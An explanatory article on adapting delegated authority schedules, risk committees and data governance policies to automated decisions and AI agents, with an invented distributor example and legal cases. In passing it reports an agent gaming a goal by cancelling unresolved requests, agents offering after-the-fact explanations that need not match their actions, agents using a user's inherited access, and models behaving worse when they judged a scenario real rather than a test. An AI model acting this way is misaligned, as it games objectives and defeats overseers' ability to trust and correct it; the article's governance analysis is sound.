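# Delegated authority schedules, risk committees and data governance policies for automated decisions

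## What the three instruments are and what they assume about the person deciding

A company too large for its owners to run in person has to decide who may commit its money, who oversees its risks, and who may use its information. Companies have three old instruments for this. A delegated authority schedule, also called a delegation of authority matrix, is a table of which roles may approve which commitments, up to what value. A risk committee is a board committee that oversees how much risk the company takes and whether its controls work. A data governance policy is a set of rules on who owns each kind of company data, who may use it, and who must check and delete it.

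All three instruments took shape when a person made each decision. Companies have since handed many decisions to software. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging that particular case. The newest source of such decisions is the AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The instruments depend on several facts about people that companies have rarely needed to write down, and most of those facts do not hold for software.

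### The delegated authority schedule

A small schedule fits in four rows, like the one below for an invented wholesale distributor. The distributor is the worked example from here on.

| Role | May approve purchase orders |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Up to $10,000 |
| Purchasing manager | Up to $50,000 |
| Finance chief | Up to $250,000 |
| Board | Above $250,000 |

A buyer who wants $32,000 of stock prepares the order and sends it to the purchasing manager. The table does not limit how many $9,000 orders the same buyer may approve in a day. A buyer at the distributor places 20 orders in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes, and the company has never needed such a limit.

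Real schedules have more columns. *Authority Levels and Delegation Policy* (2021), from the Australian wheel manufacturer Carbon Revolution, has rows running from a storeman, who may approve up to $5,000 of production supplies, to the board, which approves any general expense of $300,000 or more. The policy limits discounts by percentage, to 5% for a department head and 20% for the chief executive. It limits contracts by length as well as value, so the finance chief may sign off an ordinary contract only if it is worth no more than $100,000 and lasts no more than three years.

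Other rules prevent staff from getting around the table. Carbon Revolution forbids staff to split a transaction to stay under a limit, approve anything in which they have a personal interest, or ask a subordinate to approve something they started themselves. A manager may give authority to a direct report in writing for at most six months, but the direct report may not pass it on. Passing on part of one's delegated authority to another person or system is called sub-delegation, and organizations have different rules about it. The University of Waikato's *Financial Authority Policy*, last reviewed in October 2026, allows it temporarily at the New Zealand university, for instance during long leave, if the line manager and the chief financial officer agree.

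In the autumn of 2024, the accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, surveyed more than 200 of the Society's members. Nearly 90% had a delegation policy, according to EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*. *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 79% had a formal or written policy and 11% an informal one. The share among companies at large is probably lower, because the respondents work in corporate governance.

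The survey is more useful on how companies maintain the policy. Some 54% of respondents preferred a matrix with a memo explaining it. EY reports that 73% of companies manage the policy centrally, with the legal department, the finance department and the board as its main custodians. Morrison gives the same figure for companies where the legal department maintains it, which is a narrower claim. Only 40% train staff regularly on changes to the policy (about 35% in Morrison's account), and 36% named insufficient training as their chief difficulty. Nearly half (49%) had no formal materiality policy, meaning no agreed rule for how large a matter must be to count as important.

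In many companies, approval limits are based partly on someone's judgment, and staff learn the rules from colleagues or the intranet. This has drawbacks. EY's *Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release* (2025) lists bottlenecks, inconsistent decisions and excessive discretion among the risks of a poor policy. But people mostly cope. For example, a new buyer who is unsure whether an unusual purchase needs a second approval can ask a colleague.

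### The risk committee

A board creates a risk committee by giving it a charter, a document of a few pages that fixes its purpose, members and calendar. ICANN's *Risk Committee Charter* (2025) is a compact specimen. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names, appoints between three and seven board members to the committee. They oversee the way the organisation identifies and ranks its risks, receive the findings of internal audit, and make recommendations to the board on risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. The charter also fixes the committee's clock:

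| Event | Timing |
|---|---|
| Regular meetings | At least three a year, normally with a week's notice |
| Special meeting | At least 48 hours' notice, at the call of the chair or any two members |
| Decision by email | Voting lasts two to seven days, and every voting member must agree |
| Preliminary report of each meeting's actions | Within seven working days, where feasible |
| Published report of activities | Twice a year |

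The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, requires large American banks to have a risk committee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the committee to have a written charter approved by the board and risk management as its only function. Under a parallel rule, as published by CustomsMobile, the committee must meet and receive reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly.

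A committee of this kind relies on what other people tell it, and between meetings it needs someone to warn it of problems. It can also do little when warned. Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, recounts that the committee at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, tolerated breaches of important internal risk controls, and that Credit Suisse's American risk committee allowed lending to one rich person's investment office that cost the bank $5.5 billion. Software was not to blame in either case, so the human decisions against which automated ones are compared are themselves of uneven quality.

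### The data governance policy

A data governance policy sorts the company's data into classes and gives each class an owner, who is a named role and usually the head of the department that depends on the data most. The owner decides who may use the data and for what. Part of the invented distributor's policy might look like this:

| Class of data | Owner | Permitted use | Check | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
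| Supplier bank details | Finance chief | Accounts payable, to pay invoices | A clerk telephones the supplier before changing them | Seven years after the last payment |
| Supplier price lists | Purchasing manager | Buyers, to place orders | A buyer compares them with the signed contract | Two years after a new list arrives |
| Customer order history | Head of sales | Sales and purchasing staff, to forecast demand | Sales staff correct errors each month | After five years |
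| Staff records | Head of personnel | Personnel staff and line managers, to manage employment | Each employee reviews their own record yearly | Seven years after the employee leaves |

The third column contains a purpose as well as a list of users. This reflects purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not freely use data collected for one purpose for another. A buyer may look up a customer's order history to forecast demand, but breaks the rule by looking up the same record to see what a neighbour's shop is selling. Because the two lookups differ only in the buyer's intention and the database would record identical queries, the policy depends on the buyer to follow the rule.

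### Splitting the work between people

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that nobody can both start it and complete it. At Carbon Revolution, the person who raises a purchase order may not authorise it or, apart from a list of exceptions, approve the payment. An online bank payment of $1,000 or more needs two authorisers. Fraud then takes two dishonest people, and a second person has a chance to catch mistakes. The practice is also standard well beyond private companies. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, treats it as part of the basic design of controls.

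The three lines model applies a similar division to the whole organisation. The first line is everyone in the business who makes decisions and owns the resulting risks, including buyers and managers. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs, takes no management decisions and is accountable to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current statement of the model on 8 July 2026, replacing its earlier position paper. The revision keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

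The IIA's earlier paper began from the premise that "Organizations are human undertakings". That is already less true of the second line than it was. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, observes that compliance checks now often run automatically alongside the first line's work, continuously or in real time. Both divisions still work because two people have separate interests and seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. Two logins belonging to copies of one AI model formally satisfy segregation of duties, but the copies can share every blind spot.

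### What the person deciding has to be like

Read together, these documents contain a fairly complete description of the employee for whom their authors wrote them. It has six parts.

The instruments assume that the person deciding makes few decisions in a day, so a limit on each transaction is enough for most purposes. The University of Waikato applies its limits to single transactions and controls the total through the annual budget, which budget holders may not exceed without the chief financial officer's written approval. Carbon Revolution puts a monthly limit on company credit cards. Both are cumulative limits, caps on a total over a period, and the periods are long because a person needs weeks to do much damage with small purchases. The schedule relies on this assumption most, but the risk committee relies on it too, since meeting every three or four months makes sense only if little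 can go wrong in between. People still get overloaded. In figures from APQC, a benchmarking organisation, 38% name employee overload as a challenge in making delegation work.

The employee is also one identifiable person who changes little from day to day. Managers at Carbon Revolution file a specimen signature for the finance staff to compare with approvals. Each authoriser of online bank payments has a security token that nobody else may use, and an emailed approval counts only if the approver personally sends it. Waikato attaches authority to the position, so someone who changes jobs loses the old authority. These rules assume that each name belongs to one human being at any given time. The data governance policy makes the same assumption when it allows a role to use a class of data.

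Judgement beyond the written rule is harder to see in the documents because it is implied by vague wording. At Carbon Revolution, the person who processes a payment must have "a reasonable belief" that colleagues have applied the policy correctly, and must stand aside from a decision even if a conflict of interest is only "perceived". The ban on splitting transactions depends on knowing what counts as one transaction. A buyer can tell whether two orders to the same supplier on the same afternoon are a split or whether the warehouse rang back to ask for more. Purpose limitation needs the same kind of judgement, so the data governance policy is the instrument most exposed when that judgement is missing.

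Schedules also rely on fear of sanction. Waikato warns staff that a breach may lead to disciplinary action. Carbon Revolution leaves ultimate responsibility with the manager who delegated the authority, which gives that manager a reason to choose carefully. A schedule does not physically stop anyone, and it works mostly because people want to keep their jobs and reputations. An access right is what a person or system is technically able to do, which may be more than the company has authorised. Where it is, the wish to keep one's job and reputation may be all that enforces the written limit. In human organisations, excess access can go unused for years.

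The three instruments assume that the person deciding will notice what looks odd. A clerk stops at an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, or at an order for forty pallets when the usual number is four. Carbon Revolution tells cardholders to report fraudulent activity immediately if they notice it, but no procedure could set out in advance what they will notice. The risk committee depends most on this, because its agenda consists largely of what people lower down found strange enough to report. The checks in a data governance policy also depend on it, since a clerk who phones a supplier about new bank details listens for hesitation as well as for the account number.

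The last assumption is that the person can explain the decision afterwards. At Carbon Revolution, a manager who temporarily delegates authority must state the reason in the email, and one whose project has overrun must account for it to the chief executive and the finance chief. Internal auditors interview people, and the risk committee questions executives, who have questioned their own staff. These explanations may be self-serving, but the listener can ask follow-up questions, compare accounts, and judge whether to trust the person with the same decision again.

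### Three kinds of automation

Software replaces this person in quite different ways that are all called "automation." The distributor could hand over three kinds of decisions.

A company could write a fixed rule to order 40 more cases of an item at the contract price whenever stock falls below 25 cases. Whoever writes the rule decides every order in advance, and the software applies it without variation. Companies already have written policies that come close to this. Carbon Revolution uses blanket purchase orders for raw materials with an agreed price and repeated, sizeable demand. It creates the order once, and staff then reorder against it. Approval limits are far higher for these reorders than for other spending, so a plant manager may approve up to $500,000 against an existing blanket order but only $20,000 of general expenses. Letting one decision cover many orders is tolerable when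 the orders hardly vary.

In a model-scored decision, a statistical model fitted to past cases calculates a number for each new one, and a threshold turns that number into an action. The distributor might offer a customer 30 days' credit whenever the model estimates the chance of default at below 2%, even though nobody wrote a rule for that customer. The possible actions are still few (grant, refuse or refer to a person), and the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

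A company gives an AI agent a goal, such as keeping the warehouse stocked at reasonable cost, and the agent works out the steps. It may read suppliers' emails, compare quotations, place an order, change it and request a payment. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Australian directors from the law firm MinterEllison, distinguishes agents from other AI systems by this autonomy, which can extend to finding strategies that neither their developers nor their users anticipated and creating further agents.

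| Assumption | Fixed rule | Model-scored decision | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisions a day | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One stable identity | Holds until someone edits the rule | Holds until someone retrains the model | Weak: copies can run at once, and behaviour can change without notice |
| Judgement beyond the written rule | Absent | Limited to patterns in past cases | Present in part, and unreliable |
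| Fear of sanction | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Noticing what looks odd | Only what the rule's author foresaw | Only what shows in the model's inputs | Uneven |
| Explaining afterwards | Holds: anyone can read the rule | Partial: the score is exact, the reasons often obscure | Fluent, but hard to rely on |

Fixed rules break more of these assumptions than their long and mostly trouble-free use suggests. They fully satisfy only one, that someone can explain the decision, but this makes up for much of the rest. If the distributor orders 40 cases of something nobody wants, the purchasing manager can find the rule, see who wrote it and change it that morning. With a scoring model, the manager can do only part of this, but the model handles cases for which nobody could have written a rule.

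The agent's column is awkward because an agent often seems to have human capacities that the simpler systems plainly lack. It can read the whole authority policy in seconds, so the training problem in EY's survey nearly disappears. It may well query an unfamiliar supplier. But these capacities are uneven, and good behaviour on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how an agent will handle unusual ones. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent told to reduce customer waiting times that starts cancelling unresolved requests. An employee who did that would know it was cheating. The researchers conclude that governance based on intent is insufficient for agents, since outcomes can go wrong even when everyone has deployed the system in good faith, and errors can spread before anyone detects them.

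An automated agent's identity and explanations are less reliable than they may appear. Many agents run on a model owned by an outside provider, and Evans and colleagues point out that the provider may update it without notice. The agent's behaviour then changes while its name and limit in the schedule stay the same. An agent will also readily give a reason for any order it has placed, but the model composes that reason after the event, and it need not match whatever produced the order.

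Another weakness of the data governance policy is that it protects each class of data separately. It assumes that a person in purchasing sees purchasing data and has neither the time nor the curiosity to look at much else. Evans and colleagues warn that an agent working across personnel, finance and operational data may act on a sensitive inference that no single dataset would have revealed. Each use might comply with the policy even though no data owner had approved the combination.

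The distributor is about to install a purchasing agent. Giving it a row in the schedule is an obvious and sensible step, and Evans and colleagues also recommend role descriptions and authority matrices for agents. The agent might get the buyer's row, with its $10,000 limit, but that limit was safe only for a buyer, who places 20 orders in eight hours. The agent can place 2,000 in the same time, about one every 14 seconds, each within the limit and together worth up to $20 million. It could place as many orders as a buyer places in a quarter, about 1,300, in a little over five hours. If somebody called a special meeting of the risk committee at the first of those orders, with the minimum notice in ICANN's charter, the meeting would still be almost 43 hours away when the agent placed the last.

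## Settling what may be handed to a system and who answers for it

Before the distributor writes a row for its purchasing agent, it should find out how many decisions it has already handed to software. There are probably more than its managers think, because somebody bought a program and left its settings unchanged, the program began committing the company's money, and in most cases nobody treated this as a delegation.

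### Finding the decisions that software already makes

The practical test is to ask who decides now, and the easiest way to apply it is to work backwards from things that have happened. The finance staff can take last month's bank statement, purchase ledger, renewed contracts and changed records, pick about twenty cases of each kind, and ask who looked at each case and could have stopped it. If nobody did, it was an automated decision. At the distributor the search might produce this list:

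| What happened | What set it off | Who judged that case | Who chose the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock order went to a supplier | Stock fell below 25 cases | Nobody | Purchasing manager |
| An invoice was paid | The amount was within 2% of the order | Nobody | Nobody: vendor default |
| A software contract renewed for a year | Nobody cancelled it in time | Nobody | Nobody: vendor default |
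| A small shop was refused credit | The model put the risk of default at 2% or more | A clerk, who follows the score | Finance chief |
| A customer was promised a refund | The website's chatbot answered a question | Nobody | Head of sales |

The vendor defaults deserve the most attention because no one at the company chose them. Even with a 2% tolerance on invoices, a distributor that orders $10 million of stock a year would lose nearly $200,000 if every supplier overcharged by just under 2%, and no one would have approved the overcharges. The schedule ought to specify who may set that tolerance.

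An inventory of AI models would miss the first three rows, which involve no AI, and it can mislead even where there is a model. An article in Solicitors Journal (2026), a British legal magazine, argues that the model is the wrong unit to count, because an agent also consists of its objective, memory, data, tools and credentials, and a change to any of them may change the risk. The article adds that an agent can inherit a user's access. At the distributor, orders an agent placed with a buyer's access might appear in the ledger under the buyer's name. One simple check is to look for approvals recorded under a person's name at unlikely hours, such as three in the morning.

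Scores are harder to classify, since a person often decides what to do with the score. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

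The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that producing a score is itself the automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

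They also argued on practical grounds that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the agency would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information. The applicant would then have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. A company that buys scores from a vendor should expect the same problem and specify in the contract who will explain them.

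The distributor can apply a similar test to its credit clerk. If the clerk handled 400 applications last year and departed from the score in three, the company should list the score as the decision and the clerk as someone who passes it on. The Court of Justice of the European Union set no percentage, and a score that is one factor among several may not count as the decision. Whether the clerk's review is real is a separate and difficult question.

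### Why software cannot hold a delegation

Authority in a company starts with the board. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs companies incorporated in that US state, the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board. Section 198A of the Australian Corporations Act, reproduced in AustLII's *Powers of directors*, uses almost the same words. The phrase "under the direction of" makes a delegated authority schedule possible, because directors can direct a business without approving its purchase orders.

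Delaware law requires every director to be a human being and every member of a board committee to be a director, so a company cannot give an AI system a seat on its risk committee. Directors may rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but the provision describes each of those advisers as a person. A director who relies on a forecast that the finance chief has presented is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who took it directly from an AI agent. The closest the Delaware Code comes to a board decision that takes effect automatically is a director's advance consent, which may depend on a future event. The consent must take effect within 60 days, and the director can revoke it until it does.

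In *Grimes v Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how much a board may delegate. A shareholder of DSC Communications complained that the board had given away its powers through its contract with the chief executive, James Donald. The contract made him responsible for general management and entitled him to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably. The court rejected the claim. It held that an informed decision to delegate is a business judgement like any other, although directors may not give up their core duties in managing the company. For automated decisions, the important condition is that the board's decision was informed. A board that has knowingly allowed software to place stock orders has made a judgement that a court will usually respect, but this is harder to say of a board that never learned about the invoice tolerance.

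The Australian statute is more specific about who may receive a delegation. Section 198D allows directors to delegate any of their powers to a committee of directors, a director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. *Rights of directors*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, paraphrases this as a power to delegate to "anyone", and notes that the company must record the delegation in its minute book. The paraphrase is misleading for software, because the delegate must be a person. Australian law counts companies as persons, so the distributor could delegate purchasing to an outside firm that uses an agent, but not to the agent itself.

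Edelman (2023), in *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations*, describes a delegate as "a person who acts for themself". *Delegating board powers*, guidance from ORIC, also defines a delegate as a person and requires the board to check how delegates use their powers. ORIC is the Australian regulator of Indigenous corporations, which operate under a different Act. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), no legal system has yet given an AI system personhood. The nearest exceptions are online organisations, run partly by code, that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise as legal entities, though legal personhood belongs to the organisation and not its software.

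Under section 190 of the Corporations Act, a director is responsible for what a delegate does with a delegated power as if the directors had exercised it themselves. The director is not responsible if they believed, on reasonable grounds, that the delegate would comply with directors' duties and was reliable and competent. They must also have formed the belief about reliability and competence in good faith, and after proper inquiry where the circumstances called for it. These rules assume a delegate who can owe and understand duties. A director could hold the required beliefs about a purchasing manager who runs an agent well, but it is doubtful that anyone could hold them about the agent itself.

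A company may still use software, but a person holds the authority and exercises it through the software, much as a treasurer once used a machine that printed signatures on cheques. The schedule's wording should reflect this. The row "Purchasing agent: may approve purchase orders up to $10,000" purports to give authority to software, which cannot hold it. A better row would be "Purchasing manager: may approve purchase orders up to $50,000, and may place orders of up to $10,000 each through the purchasing agent."

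Under the second wording, the manager can never pass to the agent more authority than she has. If the agent creates further agents, as some can, they too are means by which she acts, so no one has to trace authority through a chain of software delegates. If she leaves, no one holds the authority under which the agent is running, whereas under the first wording the agent would carry on. The schedule should therefore provide that the agent stops placing orders until a successor has accepted responsibility for it in writing.

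### When an order outside the schedule still binds the company

A schedule is an internal document that suppliers have usually never seen. If the agent, with its limit of $10,000, orders $40,000 of garden hoses, the law of agency makes it difficult for the distributor to refuse to pay on the grounds that the order broke the rules.

In law, an agent is someone with authority to create legal relations between a principal, here the company, and outsiders. Blycha and colleagues set out the kinds of authority. Express actual authority is what the principal has explicitly granted, for example in a schedule. Implied actual authority follows from the circumstances, such as the agent's position or what is reasonably incidental to the express grant. Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, can arise without any grant, when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that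 the agent has authority and the outsider reasonably relies on that.

The case therefore depends on the principal's conduct. If the distributor told its suppliers that orders from a certain address were firm, and paid for six months of them without question, the hose supplier has a strong case. An unusual size or a strange delivery address would weaken it, because the supplier's reliance must be reasonable. If the distributor discovers the order and sells the hoses anyway, it will probably have ratified the contract, or approved it after the event, and so lost its defence.

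These rules need some adaptation for software, which is not a person and so not a legal agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges who publish statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed part of this problem in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs, requires another legal person who is liable, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. AI cannot be that person, but SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that a company may still be liable if it adopted or authorised an AI system's output or held it out as its own. The company may also have been negligent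 in how it designed, tested or deployed the system, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. The statement carries weight with lawyers but does not bind courts.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The customer, whose grandmother had died, asked about reduced bereavement fares, and the chatbot told him that he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, claims after travel were not allowed. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its terms, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision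 set no binding precedent, and it concerned a small claim over a misleading statement, not a contract made by software. It is still useful to anyone drafting a delegated authority schedule, because the airline was liable even though its written policy was correct.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a contract dispute over automated trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange that lost its supply of market prices one day in April 2017. B2C2, a trading firm, had written a fallback price into its own program in case this happened, and the program sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. No person on either side saw the trades happen. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended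 from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not known of any such mistake and held Quoine to the contracts.

That reasoning worked because the program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had written, so the judges could look to him for the relevant state of mind. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices. Blycha and colleagues point out that attributing a programmer's intention to software becomes more strained as its behaviour departs from what anyone foresaw. In the case of the purchasing agent, perhaps nobody wrote any code about garden hoses or even thought about them.

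It is therefore unsettled how courts will treat contracts made by AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic told investors in November 2026, in the registration statement for its share offering, that it is unclear whether and when an agent's actions could create binding obligations for the user or the business that deploys it. They also report that some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, partly because there is no agreed way to verify what a customer authorised. They leave open whether a digital credential that an agent shows to a counterparty could itself amount to a representation of authority, even if it overstates what the principal granted.

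A company can reduce this uncertainty without waiting for the courts. The distributor should tell its suppliers in writing that orders above $10,000 do not bind it unless the purchasing manager has confirmed them, and say the same in its standard terms. A supplier who knows of the limit cannot reasonably rely on the agent's apparent authority for a larger order. The notice protects the distributor only against suppliers who have received it, and only while the distributor enforces the limit. If accounts payable regularly pays for larger orders that the manager has not confirmed, suppliers can fairly conclude that the limit no longer applies.

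### Public bodies

A company is usually bound by a contract even if nobody there considered it, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have taken the company's messages to mean. But a public body's decision can be overturned if no human considered it, because statutes give its powers to particular officials.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter from the tax office stating that a lump sum of about $839,000 would settle his debt, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. An official had entered some details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. After the taxpayer paid, the tax office said that it had never decided to waive the remaining interest. The Federal Court agreed by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward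 expression of it, and that the letter was not backed by such a process. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the law had to adapt to a world in which automated systems increasingly make decisions.

The result was hard on the taxpayer, who could not have known that no one had thought about his letter. It was also awkward for government, since an agency that automated thousands of decisions might not have legally made any of them. Legislatures have dealt with this by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the minister as having made them. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The British wording is the better model for a company's schedule because it requires a particular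 person to be responsible for the system.

A deeming provision settles whether there is a decision, but does not make that decision fair or correct. A public body that relies on one still needs to check that it covers the power in question, and should do so before adopting any wording borrowed from a company.

### Decisions the law restricts

Even where a person holds the authority, the law may not allow that person to exercise it entirely through software. The main European rules fit in a short table:

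| Rule | Decisions covered | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Prohibited unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Much the same, where no human is meaningfully involved | Generally allowed with safeguards; restricted for sensitive data | February 2026 |
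| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, such as recruitment and personal credit scoring | Providers make human oversight possible; deployers assign competent people to it | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Although Article 22 is phrased as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in SCHUFA that it prohibits in principle the automated decisions it covers, whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Such decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, except in narrow cases.

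The UK reversed the starting point with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles. A company may now make significant decisions by automated means on most of the usual legal grounds for using data, provided that it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A restriction close to the old prohibition still applies to decisions based on sensitive data. A distributor could therefore use a credit model lawfully for customers in Leeds but need an exception to use the same model for customers in Lyon.

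The EU AI Act adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

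Most of what the distributor's purchasing agent does is outside these rules, since buying hoses from a company is not a decision about a person. But a sole trader is a person in data protection law, so an agent that ends a sole trader's contract may have taken a decision with legal effects on that person. The credit model raises the same issue whenever the applicant is an individual shopkeeper.

A company can also set limits of its own. Evans and colleagues recommend that boards agree "bright lines", things no agent may ever do independently. Their examples are decisions with significant legal or regulatory consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. The distributor might add changes to supplier bank details, because a payment to a fraudster's account is hard to recover.

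### Employee, instrument or actor

Lawyers disagree about how a company should think of an agent once the company has decided what to delegate to it. The disagreement is easiest to judge with an example. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, the purchasing agent buys $9,400 of garden hoses because it has mistaken a supplier's promotional email for evidence of customer demand. The order is within the limit and the supplier is approved. The confirmation goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, and on Monday the hoses are on a lorry.

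Some writers would treat an agent much like an employee and give it its own row in the schedule. Evans and colleagues suggest that directors think of agents as a new category of worker. They would classify each agent by its function, its predictability, the environment it works in, the systems and data it can reach, and how independently it acts. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at the American firm Debevoise & Plimpton, propose adapting the controls companies already use for staff. They would keep an agent's access rights separate from its authority, test agents with significant authority under realistic and adversarial conditions, and respond to breaches by restricting, reconfiguring, suspending or decommissioning the agent.

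Treating an agent like a member of staff is appealing because companies already know how to limit what staff can do. A manager who would never give a new buyer the password to the payments system can see at once why an agent should not have it. The comparison also helps managers notice gaps like the one Evans and colleagues describe, in which an agent authorised to book travel may also have the technical access to approve expenses unless someone has explicitly ruled that out.

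The comparison doesn't settle who is responsible for the Sunday order. The agent had a role and stayed within its limit, but it made a poor judgement. If a human buyer had placed the order, the purchasing manager would have talked to the buyer, who would be more careful next time. The company can reconfigure the agent but cannot hold it responsible, and a row headed "purchasing agent" names no one else. Neither law firm thinks that the company escapes liability. Evans and colleagues state that organisations will generally be liable for their AI systems under Australian law, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's obligations. The danger is that a manager may read the row as drafted and assume that the agent's orders are no longer her responsibility.

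The second view is that the agent is an instrument of a human delegate. On this view the purchasing manager bought the hoses, just as if she had set a reorder rule badly. This fits company law, which recognises only persons as delegates, and the UK taskforce's approach of looking for a legal person who authorised or adopted the output. It also means that every row of the delegated authority schedule names a person.

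The obvious objection to holding her responsible is that she did not choose the hoses and was asleep when the agent ordered them. Blycha and colleagues strengthen this objection by comparing agents to children. The law divides responsibility between a child and a parent, which works because a parent acts at the child's speed and can correct each act. A person responsible for an agent cannot keep up with it, and penalising her afterwards has not been shown to affect what the agent does next. As a remedy, they propose a public register of agents with legal terms that software checks before every act. They designed this system themselves and are still testing it.

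The objection is a good reason not to blame the manager for each order, but a much weaker reason not to hold her accountable for the arrangement. She chose to run the agent at weekends, accepted its limit, and let confirmations go to a mailbox nobody read. She can fairly answer for those choices if she had the power to choose differently. If the IT department controlled all the settings, the company has named the wrong person.

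The third position is that controls designed for tools do not suit systems that act. Solicitors Journal accepts that traditional governance is necessary but argues that it is no longer enough. Approval assumes that a system will stay the same, it argues, whereas an agent's behaviour changes with the documents it retrieves and the state left by its earlier actions. A prohibition in the agent's instructions is also not a technical barrier. The journal cites experiments by Anthropic in which models behaved worse when they described a scenario as real than when they described it as a test, but concedes that these simulated results are not evidence of how models routinely behave. It concludes that legal exposure follows the delegation, so a company that gave a system the means to bind it cannot defend itself by saying that no person intended the result.

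In a dispute over the hoses, they would expect a court to ask what the agent was able to do, which actions were technically prevented and which were only forbidden, whether anyone could have intervened in practice, and whether the company can reconstruct what happened. The unread mailbox would look bad. This is the most probing of the three analyses, and a company should be able to answer those questions before it switches an agent on. But calling the agent an actor does not settle what the distributor should write in its schedule, because someone still has to hold the authority, and legally that can only be a person or a company.

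So the schedule should treat the agent as an instrument. The methods borrowed from staff management remain useful for running it, and the critics' questions are a good test of whether the named person has any real control. However, if the Sunday order had been for $40,000, it might have seemed to be within the manager's authority, because she may approve up to $50,000 herself and the agent is her instrument. The entry must therefore state that her authority to act through the agent is smaller than her authority to act in person.

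### Writing the entry

The accountable owner is the named person who answers for what a system does under the schedule. For the purchasing agent, this should be the purchasing manager. The head of IT can keep the agent running but has no authority to buy hoses and may not know how many the company needs. The software vendor is outside the company and will have limited its liability by contract. A committee is also a poor choice, because each member can assume that another is monitoring the agent.

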